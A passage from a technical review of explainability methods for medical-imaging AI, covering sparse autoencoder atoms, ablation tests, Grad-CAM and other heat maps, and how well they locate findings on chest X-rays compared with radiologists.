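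*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether atoms in language models stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rarely used atom stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Commonly used atoms were much more stable. The X-ray equivalent of rewording would be a second image of the same patient. If the same pattern holds for X-rays, the atoms for rare findings would be the least dependable.

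### How an atom gets its name

Training identifies each atom only by a number. To name an atom, researchers usually find the images that contain the most of it and look for what they have in common. When there are tens of thousands of atoms, they leave this comparison to a language model.

For chest X-rays, the language model is often given only the radiology reports for an atom's top images, not the images themselves. Suppose an atom responds to chest drains. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, so most of the reports will mention pneumothorax, and the language model may name the atom after the disease. The top images can also be unrepresentative, since an atom that fires strongly for pacemakers may fire weakly for many other things.

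Researchers test the names with a second language model. In one common test, it reads the name and guesses which new samples activate the atom. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used another test on CT and MRI images, in which the second model sees an atom's top images and ranks five descriptions, one of them the atom's own. It put the right description first for 83 of 100 atoms from one network and 70 of 100 from another, where guessing would give 20. These were the 100 atoms of each network that scored highest on a measure of having a single meaning, out of more than 3,500 in use. The second model saw the same images as the model that wrote the description, so the test doesn't show how well the description fits the atom's other images.

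In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied automatic naming to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. On CheXpert images, the atoms of their sparse autoencoder were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's raw features. A name can pass any of these tests without explaining the network's predictions, because the tests measure when an atom is active, not how its activity affects them.

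### Writing reports from atoms

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) was the first chest X-ray study to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task. The team started with Rad-DINO, a network that summarises a radiograph in 768 numbers, and trained a dictionary of 49,152 atoms on 239,931 images from MIMIC-CXR. Their encoder calculates which atoms are active separately from their amounts, which reduces the shrinkage described above. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named each atom using the reports for the images that activated it most strongly. For a new X-ray, the system lists the names of the active atoms, and the language model turns the list into a report.

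This system's report contains only what the names of the atoms provide, so the explanation of a sentence is faithful in the sense that the sentence comes from a named atom that was active. But the name can be wrong. If an atom for chest drains is named "pneumothorax", the system will report a pneumothorax in every patient with a drain, and its explanation will not reveal the error.

The reports were reasonably accurate. When each sentence was checked against the radiologist's report, the system scored 37.2, compared with 36.9 for CheXagent, a publicly available report generator, and 50.4 for MAIRA-2, the best system at the time. On an F-score for 14 findings, the system reached 34.3 and CheXagent 22.5, which Abdulaal and colleagues report as an improvement of up to 52%. But copying the report of the most similar training image scored 25.5, so CheXagent was a weak baseline on this measure.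 A radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports and made 7% fewer edits to the system's reports than to the others. With one reader and 30 reports, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Abdulaal and colleagues also tested the atoms by changing them. They trained an image generator to draw a chest X-ray from Rad-DINO's 768 numbers, then raised or lowered the amount of a single atom and redrew the X-ray. A pacemaker appeared when they added the pacemaker atom and disappeared when they removed it. An atom for an enlarged heart behaved similarly. This is much better evidence than a gallery of top images, because it checks an atom's name against the result of an intervention. It shows that these two atoms carry the information their names suggest, but not that any diagnosis depends on them. Two atoms are also a small sample of 49,152, so the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's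 description of the method as "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder.

### Atoms inside a radiology language model

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) scored nearly all of their atoms in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, which gives a better idea of how many are usable. They studied MAIRA-2, a language model that writes reports from X-rays and text such as the reason for the scan. It processes text in small pieces called tokens and represents each X-ray as 1,369 more. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 atoms on the features of individual tokens at the model's middle layer. They kept only the last token of each X-ray to avoid having to interpret incomplete images, so most of their training data came from text, including the radiologists' own findings.

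A language model that saw only text named each atom from 50 examples, and another tried to predict from the name whether the atom would be active in 200 others. Only 288 atoms (1.8%) had an F-score above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Even 0.75 is not very demanding, because the test sets were half positive where possible, and answering "active" every time would then give an F-score of 0.67. The predictions had higher recall than precision, which means the names tended to be too general.

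The best-scoring atoms included one for the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), one for the use of the word "however" to introduce a possible problem (0.93), and one for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). All three are probably real features of a model that writes reports, but the "however" atom concerns wording. An atom named after a disease may also respond more to the disease's written name than to how the disease looks.

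The team then tried to steer the model using atoms with good names. They added ten times the atom to the features of every token while MAIRA-2 wrote reports for 7,906 X-ray studies, and had a language model compare the steered reports with the originals. If the names described what the atoms do, steering with the atom for fluid around the lungs should add a mention of such fluid to the report and leave the rest unchanged.

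Steering seldom produced only the intended change. In about 35% of cases nothing changed, and in the rest unrelated changes outnumbered intended ones. Even the most successful atom made the intended change alone in only 11.3% of reports. Steering with an atom for telephoning a doctor about urgent findings added a pneumothorax and more fluid to one report. The atom for fluid around the lungs produced both intended and unrelated changes in 27.4% of cases. Some of the unrelated changes were medically reasonable, such as collapsed lung tissue next to the fluid.

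Some of the failures are weak evidence against the atoms. Adding fluid to a report that already describes fluid on both sides should change nothing, and pushing every token in the same direction by the same amount is a crude intervention. Bouzid and colleagues list other possible causes, including atoms that mix concepts and concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. Still, the names of these atoms had passed the usual test, which poorly predicted how the atoms affected the model's output.

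### Five thousand patterns and a logistic regression

*CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) returns to the design of the pneumonia model, in which atoms feed a logistic regression. The team first trained a classifier for five findings on top of BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, and reached an average accuracy of 0.88. They then trained 100 transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that takes one set of features as input and rebuilds a different set. Each had 15,000 atoms, which gave 1.5 million candidates. After filtering for consistency, frequency of use and clinical relevance, the team kept about 5,000, which they call patterns, although one passage puts the number at 500 to 1,000. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty selects 20 to 50 of them for each finding.

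The main difficulty is the transcoders' input. They have to rebuild the classifier's internal features from BiomedCLIP's features for both the image and the written report, but the classifier that the patterns are meant to explain saw only the image. The report text includes the "Impression" section, from which labelling software extracted the diagnoses. A pattern for an enlarged heart could therefore respond to the word "cardiomegaly" in the report and ignore the outline of the heart.

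A new X-ray arrives without a report, since the software is supposed to help write it. The paper doesn't explain what the transcoders receive instead of a report. If the test images came with their reports, the logistic regression had access to the answer. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the paper calls the regression's accuracy "competitive" without giving a figure.

The coefficients also belong to the new logistic regression, not to the original classifier. They are exact for the score that this regression computes, and the previous section's points about scale, suppressors and correlated atoms apply to them. When used to explain the BiomedCLIP classifier, they are a separate explanation of the kind Rudin criticised, and could be wrong even where both models make the same prediction.

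The patterns don't have names yet either. Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model describe them and then have radiologists judge the explanations for 100 test cases. The paper gives phrases such as "blunting of costophrenic angle" as examples of what the explanations might look like. The conclusion that medical AI can be "both accurate and interpretable" is therefore premature for this system.

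### What good reconstruction is worth

Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report how much of the variation in the features the dictionary accounts for, called explained variance or $R^2$, where 1 is perfect. Wesp and colleagues tested what this measure means by training dictionaries on features from BiomedParse, DINOv3 and an untrained BiomedParse network with random weights. They used 909,873 CT and MRI images from 1,844 scans and tested whether the features could identify anatomy.

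| Network | $R^2$ of the dictionaries | AUROC from original features | AUROC from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | about 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | about 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587–0.915 | not reported | 0.606–0.651 |

The dictionaries for the random network reached an $R^2$ of up to 0.915, higher than any for DINOv3, although their codes were of little use for identifying anatomy. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that the features are easy to compress, but not that the atoms are meaningful. DINOv3 had lower reconstruction scores than the other trained network but more useful codes.

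The paper's measure of single meaning separated the networks less well than its text suggests. DINOv3 scored between 0.356 and 0.714 depending on the settings, and the random network between 0.038 and 0.202. BiomedParse ranged from 0.036 to 0.394, so with some settings it did no better than the random network. The percentages of performance recovered are also easy to misread, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Ten atoms recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC, or about 0.80, but random guessing would recover 55% by the same calculation. The ten atoms kept about 73% of the network's advantage over chance. The images also showed normal anatomy, and telling a liver from a lung is easier than finding early pneumonia.

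### Random atoms in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the opposite experiment, keeping the trained network and making parts of the dictionary random. In the first baseline, the atoms kept their random starting directions and only the encoder could learn. In the second, the encoder's directions stayed random. In the third, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If the usual tests detect meaningful atoms, ordinary dictionaries should score much higher than all three baselines.

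On the features of language models, the baselines scored close to ordinary dictionaries. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automatic test of how interpretable the atoms were, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single atom had to identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text. For editing facts by changing atoms, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The closest matches mostly came from the third baseline, which is far from fully random. A cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Dictionaries with completely fixed atoms rebuilt the features much less well, with an explained variance of 0.58 against 0.85 in one comparison, and scored about 0.6 for editing. They did match ordinary dictionaries at identifying concepts in some settings, probably because a few of more than 70,000 random atoms will line up with almost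 any concept by chance. The result shows a weakness in the tests, as Korznikov and colleagues stress, and doesn't prove that trained atoms are meaningless. A study of X-ray atoms should therefore report how a random dictionary does on the same test.

The team also built artificial features from 3,200 known directions to check which ones the dictionaries found. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real data, three of four kinds of sparse autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. This is worrying for medical images, because a rare disease contributes little to reconstruction error and may never get its own atom.

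### Atoms that match a concept but never fire

When researchers know the direction a network uses for a concept, they usually say a dictionary has found the concept if one of its atoms points in nearly the same direction. Bal checked whether such atoms are also active when the concept is present, using a toy network that squeezes 32 artificial concepts into eight features and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal removed the matched atom and measured the effect on the network's output.

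With a good dictionary, removing the atom matched to a concept typically changed the right output more than 100 times as much as the other outputs. For two of the 22 concepts, however, removing the matched atom did nothing because it was never active when the concept was present, even though its cosine similarity with the concept was above 0.999. The network had placed pairs of concepts at opposite ends of the same line. The usual measure of similarity ignores which way an atom points along that line, so one atom counted as a match for both concepts. Since an atom's amount can't be negative, it was active for only one of them.

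In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of 22 matched atoms never fired. The paper's abstract describes these as 77% of the concepts that passed the usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.90, but the main text identifies only one of the 17 as passing. When Bal trained the dictionaries again, 18 concepts in the poor one passed the threshold, and three of their atoms never fired. Among seven matched concepts in a small published language model, one atom never fired. The evidence better supports a share of roughly one in ten to one in six matched atoms never firing than 77%, which is still large enough to make it unsafe to infer what an atom does from geometric matching.

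### Ablating atoms, step by step

To ablate an atom is to remove it and see how the network's output changes. This is the most direct test of whether a prediction depends on an atom, but it needs two controls. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a pneumothorax classifier relies on a particular atom. She could proceed as follows:

1. Run the classifier on an X-ray and record the features at the chosen layer and the final score.
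2. Encode and decode the features with all the atoms in place, feed the rebuilt features into the remaining layers and record the new score. This is the reconstruction-only control, and any change comes from the dictionary's errors.
3. Set the amount of the chosen atom to zero, decode again and record the score. The atom's effect is the difference between this score and the one from step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 with other atoms picked at random. They must be active in the same X-ray, since removing an inactive atom does nothing, and they should contribute about as much to the features as the chosen atom does.
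5. Do this for many X-rays, and record the scores for other findings too.

In an invented example, the classifier's score is 0.90 originally, 0.82 after reconstruction and 0.55 after the atom is removed. The atom's effect is 0.27, the drop from 0.82 to 0.55, because the other 0.08 of the total drop comes from poor reconstruction. The classifier clearly depends on this atom if removing a random one lowers the score by only 0.02 on average, but if the average is 0.25, the classifier is merely sensitive to damage at that layer.

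*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats a language model that runs on rebuilt features as a proxy for the original model, which is also a useful way to think about step 2. The results of removing atoms describe the proxy, and they apply to the original only as far as the two agree. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) makes this comparison for breast X-rays by testing how well a classifier detects masses and suspicious calcifications from original and from rebuilt features. Similar average performance isn't enough to show agreement, because individual patients' scores can change in both directions and leave the average the same. Subtracting only the chosen atom's contribution from the original features avoids much of the problem, since whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild stays in place.

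Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, show why the size of the effect matters as much as its pattern. They worked with single features, which they call channels, instead of learned atoms. For each of 18 findings on chest CT, they picked the ten of 1,152 channels that best separated patients with and without it. A simple classifier had an average AUROC of 0.798 with only those ten channels and 0.793 with all of them. Setting a finding's ten channels to zero lowered the AUROC for that finding by 0.0060 on average, and for the other findings by 0.00003. The paper reports the ratio between these two drops as about 20, but it is 200.

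Turning off a finding's channels lowers its score by only 0.006, although the abstract says the score "collapses". A classifier that used only those ten channels would have dropped to 0.5, so this one must have used others that held nearly all the same information. The ten channels are therefore not necessary for detecting a finding, even though they are enough to do it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also don't compare them with ten channels picked at random. The scores come from a classifier they fitted to the network's features, so the test doesn't show what the network's own outputs depend on.

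The same redundancy complicates the ablation of atoms. If two atoms both respond to fluid around the lung, removing only one may change the output little even when removing both changes it a lot, so related atoms have to be removed together as well as one at a time. Setting an atom's amount to zero can also produce features that no real X-ray would, much like the black rectangles in the image tests. Replacing the amount with its average over many patients disrupts the features less.

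Ablation can't show whether an atom's name is right. If an atom for chest drains is named "pneumothorax" and the classifier relies on drains, removing the atom will lower the pneumothorax score and appear to confirm the name. When the name is right, engineers can use the atom to improve the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to identify shortcuts automatically in a model for CheXpert images, then trained the model to rely on them less.

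## Heat maps: how they are computed and how they fared in tests

Heat maps are the explanation doctors are most likely to see. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software use them to mark where a finding lies, according to *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022). The most common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the network's final features and its own coefficients, as does the formula for atoms in the last section, but it divides the score between places in the image instead of between atoms.

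### Grad-CAM, step by step

A network such as the DenseNet described earlier turns an X-ray into a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns with many feature values in each cell. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the value of feature $k$ in row $u$ and column $v$, and let $z$ be the score for one finding. Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023), in *SHAMSUL*, set out the calculation:

1. For every feature and cell, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly.
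2. Average each feature's gradients over the grid. This gives one weight per feature, $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}$.
3. In each cell, multiply the features by their weights and add up the products.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In the DenseNet, the score is a linear function of the features' averages over the grid:

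$$z=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

Raising one feature by 1 in one cell raises its average by $1/HW$ and the score by $w_k/HW$, whichever cell it is. All the gradients for a feature are therefore equal, and its Grad-CAM weight is just its regression coefficient divided by the number of cells. Leaving out that constant factor and the clipping in step 4 gives an older method, the class activation map:

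$$M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v), \qquad \sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(z-b)$$

The second equation follows from summing $M$ over all cells and comparing the result with the formula for $z$. The sum of the unclipped map equals the number of cells multiplied by the difference between the score and its constant. When Chapagai and colleagues computed the map both ways for eight X-rays, the results differed by at most 0.000015, on maps that peaked at about 31.

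Suppose the grid has four cells, the constant is zero, and two features have weights of 1 and −0.5:

$$1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's values sum to 2, and dividing by the number of cells, four, gives a score of 0.5. Both features average 1, so the network computes the same score, $1\times1-0.5\times1=0.5$.

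Clipping turns the two cells with −1 into zeros, so the heat map shows one hot corner and none of the evidence against the finding. If the second feature were four times as strong in a second patient, the map before clipping would be $(4,-4;\,0,-4)$ and the score would be −1. The two patients' clipped heat maps would be identical, although the first patient's probability is 0.62 and the second's would be 0.27.

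The colours can also hide how high or low the score is. Saporta and colleagues, for example, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so the hottest area got the maximum value whether the network's score for the finding was very high or very low.

The sum is exact for the cells of the grid, but not for the pixels that doctors look at. Each cell's features draw on a much larger part of the X-ray than the small square that the software colours, so a hot square over the lung can partly reflect something outside that square. The grid is also coarse. Saporta and colleagues stretched Grad-CAM maps of 14 by 14 cells over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. The identity holds only for networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, so it doesn't apply to the second network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a vision transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another and lacks that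 ending.

### Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, fades in the X-ray and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average by that pixel's total change in brightness. With enough steps, the results add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the X-ray and the blank image.

LIME divides the X-ray into patches of similar pixels and hides a random selection of them, typically repeating this a thousand times. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's score based on which patches are visible, and colours each patch by its coefficient. Since the linear model makes its own predictions, Rudin's argument about separate explanations applies directly to LIME.

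SHAP adds the patches in random order and assigns each one the average change in score when it is added. If either of two hazy patches is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, each gets 0.5. There are too many orders to try them all, so software uses a sample.

### What heat maps, atoms and coefficients each show

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Where in one X-ray the evidence for a finding lies | What the network responded to there and, after clipping, any evidence against |
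| Picture of an atom | A pattern that recurs across the whole collection | Whether the classifier uses the pattern, and whether this patient has it |
| Coefficient | Which way the score moves as the atom's value rises, and by how much | What the atom depicts, and where it appears |

Suppose a network reports a pneumothorax and the heat map is red over the upper right chest, where the X-ray shows both the edge of a collapsed lung and the tip of a drain. A reader can't tell from the heat map whether the network detects collapsed lungs or drains. A drain atom with a large positive coefficient would raise the suspicion that the network relies on drains, but it wouldn't show whether the drain affected the result for this patient.

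In a network that ends in average pooling, the three can be combined. If a dictionary rebuilds the features in each cell from atoms $d_j$ in amounts $h_j(u,v)$, with an error of $e(u,v)$, the class activation map splits into one signed map per atom:

$$M(u,v)=\sum_j (w^{T}d_j)\,h_j(u,v)+w^{T}e(u,v)$$

In the pneumothorax case, the drain atom might supply 3 of the 4 units of heat in the red area, and the lung-edge atom might supply the remaining unit. An engineer would still have to check that these atoms represent drains and lung edges.

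### Randomising the network's weights

A heat map can look convincing simply because it follows the outlines of the X-ray. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues checked for this with the weight-randomisation test described earlier, and found that many popular methods produced much the same heat maps after the weights were randomised.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, applied the test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They randomised a network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if randomisation changed its maps at least as much as its maps differ between two randomly chosen patients.

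The team tested eight methods on pneumothorax and pneumonia images. Besides Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, these included the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. XRAI sums integrated gradients over regions of the image.

Five methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. Only Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed on both. Grad-CAM also passed in the study by Chapagai and colleagues.

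Grad-CAM was almost certain to pass the randomization test on a network like the DenseNet. Its formula multiplies the features by the final layer's coefficients, so randomizing those coefficients changes the map. Passing therefore shows that the map depends on the network, but not that it describes the network well.

Arun and colleagues also checked how well maps from a fully randomised network located disease. For SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, these maps located pneumonia better than the trained network's maps did. For ordinary integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, there was no significant difference. Any success these four methods had in locating pneumonia therefore can't have come from what the network had learned.

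### Training the network again

Arun and colleagues also measured the maps' stability. They tested repeatability by training the same kind of network twice and comparing the two sets of maps, and reproducibility by comparing maps from two different kinds of network. An average similarity above 0.5 counted as a pass.

Each cell in the table gives the result for pneumothorax first, then pneumonia. The location column shows whether a method located disease better than using the same average of all the radiologists' markings for every patient.

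| Method | Location | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
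| Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | pass / pass | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |

Every method failed at least one criterion on each dataset. XRAI had the highest repeatability, with similarities of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 for SmoothGrad. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets. A map that barely depends on the network's weights will barely change when the network is retrained, so this insensitivity probably explains some of XRAI's repeatability.

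Heat maps can have low repeatability and still be faithful, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different cues. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires two models to have the same explanation. For a stricter comparison, they used networks trained on radiologists' markings, which reached similarities of 0.98 and 0.80. Those networks were trained to mark a particular area, whereas a classifier can use any evidence that predicts the label. Whatever its cause, low repeatability is a practical problem for doctors, because a software update could move the red patch without changing the diagnosis.

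### Deleting and inserting pixels

To check a heat map against the network's behaviour, researchers use a deletion test, in which they remove the hottest pixels first, then the next hottest, and record the network's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, perhaps from 0.90 to 0.40 when the hottest tenth of the image is removed, but only to 0.85 when a random tenth is removed. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so the score should rise quickly if the map is faithful. Researchers plot the scores from either test as a curve and summarise it by the area underneath.

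The weakness is that the replacement pixels can themselves change the score. As with the black rectangles discussed earlier, the score may change only because the altered image is unlike a real X-ray. A mid-grey square on a dark, healthy lung may resemble a consolidation, so replacing pixels can add evidence of pneumonia. The score may also barely change when the classifier uses the deleted pixels, because other pixels carry the same information. The same problem can arise when researchers remove atoms.

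One safeguard is to repeat the test with a different filling. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *Attention Without Grounding* for CheXagent-2, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. On VinDr-CXR images, they compared covering the area that radiologists had marked with covering a random area of the same size. Covering the marked area reduced the model's margin in favour of its answer by 0.57 more than covering the random area when the cover was grey, and by 0.69 more when it was a blur. The grey colour therefore can't explain the result, although a blurred patch is unnatural too. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, covering the marked area had no clear effect.

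The paper also reports insertion tests on a DenseNet. Restoring pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM produced an area under the curve of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but tiny, and the vision-language models that the paper says fail the test had differences of up to the same size.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, hid one square of a 16 by 16 grid at a time, recorded the change in score, and compared these changes with the heat maps. All three of Qiu's networks end in average pooling and a linear layer, so the sum identity holds exactly for their class activation maps. Even so, the rank correlation between the maps and the score changes on ChestX-ray14 averaged only 0.16 to 0.22 for class activation maps and 0.14 to 0.20 for Grad-CAM.

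Such a low correlation doesn't prove the maps are wrong. The class activation map divides up the score the network gave the original image, while occlusion measures how the score changes when part of the image is hidden. Hiding one square changes the features in many cells, and the maps had only 7 by 7 cells to compare with 256 squares. Still, a doctor who assumed that covering a red area would remove the diagnosis would often be wrong. Qiu also tried the area under the deletion curve, but it ranked the same maps differently on different networks.

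### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how well heat maps locate findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings on CheXpert's 668 test images, and three others outlined the findings independently to provide a human benchmark. The team tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. They measured overlap (the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) and hit rate (how often the hottest point lay inside the reference outline).

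Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best, but on average its overlap was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% below. The results varied greatly by finding:

- **Lung lesions** had the largest gap, with overlap 76.2% and hit rate 65.9% below the radiologists'.
- **Support devices** such as tubes and pacemakers had an overlap of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357, although the network detected them with an AUROC of 0.969. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9.
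- **Consolidation** went the other way, with overlap 56.1% above the radiologists'. Grad-CAM also had the higher overlap for atelectasis, but it didn't have a significantly higher hit rate for any finding.

Grad-CAM did worst on small, long or irregular shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. Its success on consolidation may reflect the overlap measure more than Grad-CAM's accuracy. Radiologists often disagree about where a haze ends, and a large blob can overlap a vague area better than a tight outline that is slightly off. The radiologists' outlines had an overlap of only 0.72 even for an enlarged heart, where they agreed best.

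These figures also overstate the accuracy of the maps that a hospital would see. Saporta and colleagues counted only cases where the network had correctly detected the finding, and they averaged maps from several versions of the network. A single network had lower overlap for all ten findings. Chapagai and colleagues used a single network on CheXpert and got a hit rate of 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

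Networks trained to locate an abnormality do so more accurately than heat maps. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel of a heat map as a prediction of whether it lay inside the area a radiologist had marked, and scored the maps on a measure where 1 is perfect. On pneumothorax, the eight heat-map methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained on outlines scored 0.40. On pneumonia, the heat maps scored between 0.16 and 0.52, and a network trained to locate it scored 0.60.

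### How much is just a good guess?

Arun and colleagues used the average marking as a baseline, which scored 0.14 for pneumothorax and 0.47 for pneumonia. Only XRAI beat it, even though the baseline is the same picture for every patient. Disease tends to appear in certain places, so a map can score well without containing any information about the patient.

Qiu's study measured this effect for each finding. Software drew a box around the hottest area of each map, and the box counted as correct if its overlap with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. Qiu also scored the same box after shifting it, placing it at random and centring it in the image, then compared the original with whichever placement did best. Because the box stays the same size, a map gains no advantage from producing large boxes.

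ChestX-ray14 has 984 boxes drawn by radiologists for eight findings. Averaged over findings, the DenseNet's class activation maps were correct 48% of the time, and their displaced boxes 37%. Grad-CAM was correct 53% of the time, and its displaced boxes 36%. For an enlarged heart, a displaced box succeeded in every case on a related measure, so Qiu left that finding out of the count. The two kinds of map reliably beat their displaced boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure.

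On CheXlocalize, the public release of Saporta and colleagues' outlines, the maps did better on two or three of the eight to ten findings. By one measure, Grad-CAM's boxes did slightly worse than the displaced boxes (59.8% against 60.6%).

To check that the test could be passed, Qiu applied it to the radiologists. Boxes drawn around the benchmark group's outlines scored higher than their displaced copies on seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the two groups, using the benchmark outlines as the reference, the count fell to four. The benchmark group had drawn smaller outlines, typically 68% of the area of the others, and the scores of small boxes drop more when the boxes are moved. Across all variants of the test, the radiologists' boxes scored higher than the displaced copies on four to seven findings.

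The radiologists therefore did better than the maps on the same images, but less decisively than the first count suggests. Qiu included only findings that both groups had marked, which made the radiologists' task easier. The statistical test is also strict, so a map can fail it and still be informative. On ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM found only 13% of nodules, but in the seven to ten cases where just one of the two boxes was correct, the correct box was always the original.

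Scores also depend on how software turns a map into a box. Qiu kept the cells above the midpoint between a map's lowest and highest values. By the derivation above, Grad-CAM and the class activation map should differ only in clipping, but setting negative values to zero also raises this cut-off, from 1.5 to 2 in the four-cell example. On the DenseNet, the typical box from a class activation map was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, compared with 2.8 times for Grad-CAM. Changing only the cut-off moved the class activation map's accuracy between 35% and 59%.

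### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text, and many can answer written questions about an X-ray. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 by 8 grid over images from CheXlocalize, told three such models which finding was present, and asked them for the cell where it was most prominent.

| | Average hit rate over nine findings |
|---|---|
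| Random cell | 11.9% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| Grad-CAM on a DenseNet | 59.9% |
| Radiologists | 80.1% |

Most of GPT-5's misses were in a plausible part of the body, and only 6.3% of its answers were anatomically impossible, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 92.3% on a widened central chest, ahead of Grad-CAM's 81.8%, but it also tended to choose central cells for edema, which usually lies in the lungs. With random variation switched off, MedGemma chose one of the same two cells 96.7% of the time. Comparing the answers with a fixed guess would have helped here too.

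The researchers supplied the diagnosis in this experiment, so the location given in words didn't explain a diagnosis. It also wasn't a heat map. A model could learn where edema usually appears without using that area to decide whether edema is present.

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested heat maps from seven models that match images with written descriptions. On CheXlocalize, the hottest point was in the right place for 33% of findings with CARZero, the best model, and 3% with CLIP, which was trained on general, non-medical images. CARZero's results ranged from 84% on a pneumonia collection to 6% on a pneumothorax collection. The pneumonia images come from the same source that Arun and colleagues used, where an average box outscored seven of eight methods, so much of the 84% may be due to pneumonia's usual position in the images.

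Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether such maps reflect what the model uses by examining attention, the weights that a model gives to each part of the image while composing its answer. Developers often display these weights as a heat map. On PadChest, MedGemma gave less attention to the radiologists' boxes (3.7%) than to shifted or randomly placed ones (4.2% to 5.2%). Its attention also correlated slightly negatively with the effect of hiding each patch, between −0.05 and −0.17 for different versions of the model. On VinDr-CXR the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.06, so attention seems uninformative rather than consistently highest on the patches that matter least.

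Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so it made almost no use of the image that a heat map could explain.

The paper contrasts these models with two ordinary classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps reportedly pass the same tests. The contrast is weaker on some measures. Swapping in the wrong outlines cut the DenseNet's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points, but cut one MedGemma version's by 17.1 points when the map combined attention with gradients.

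### A bad map or a bad model?

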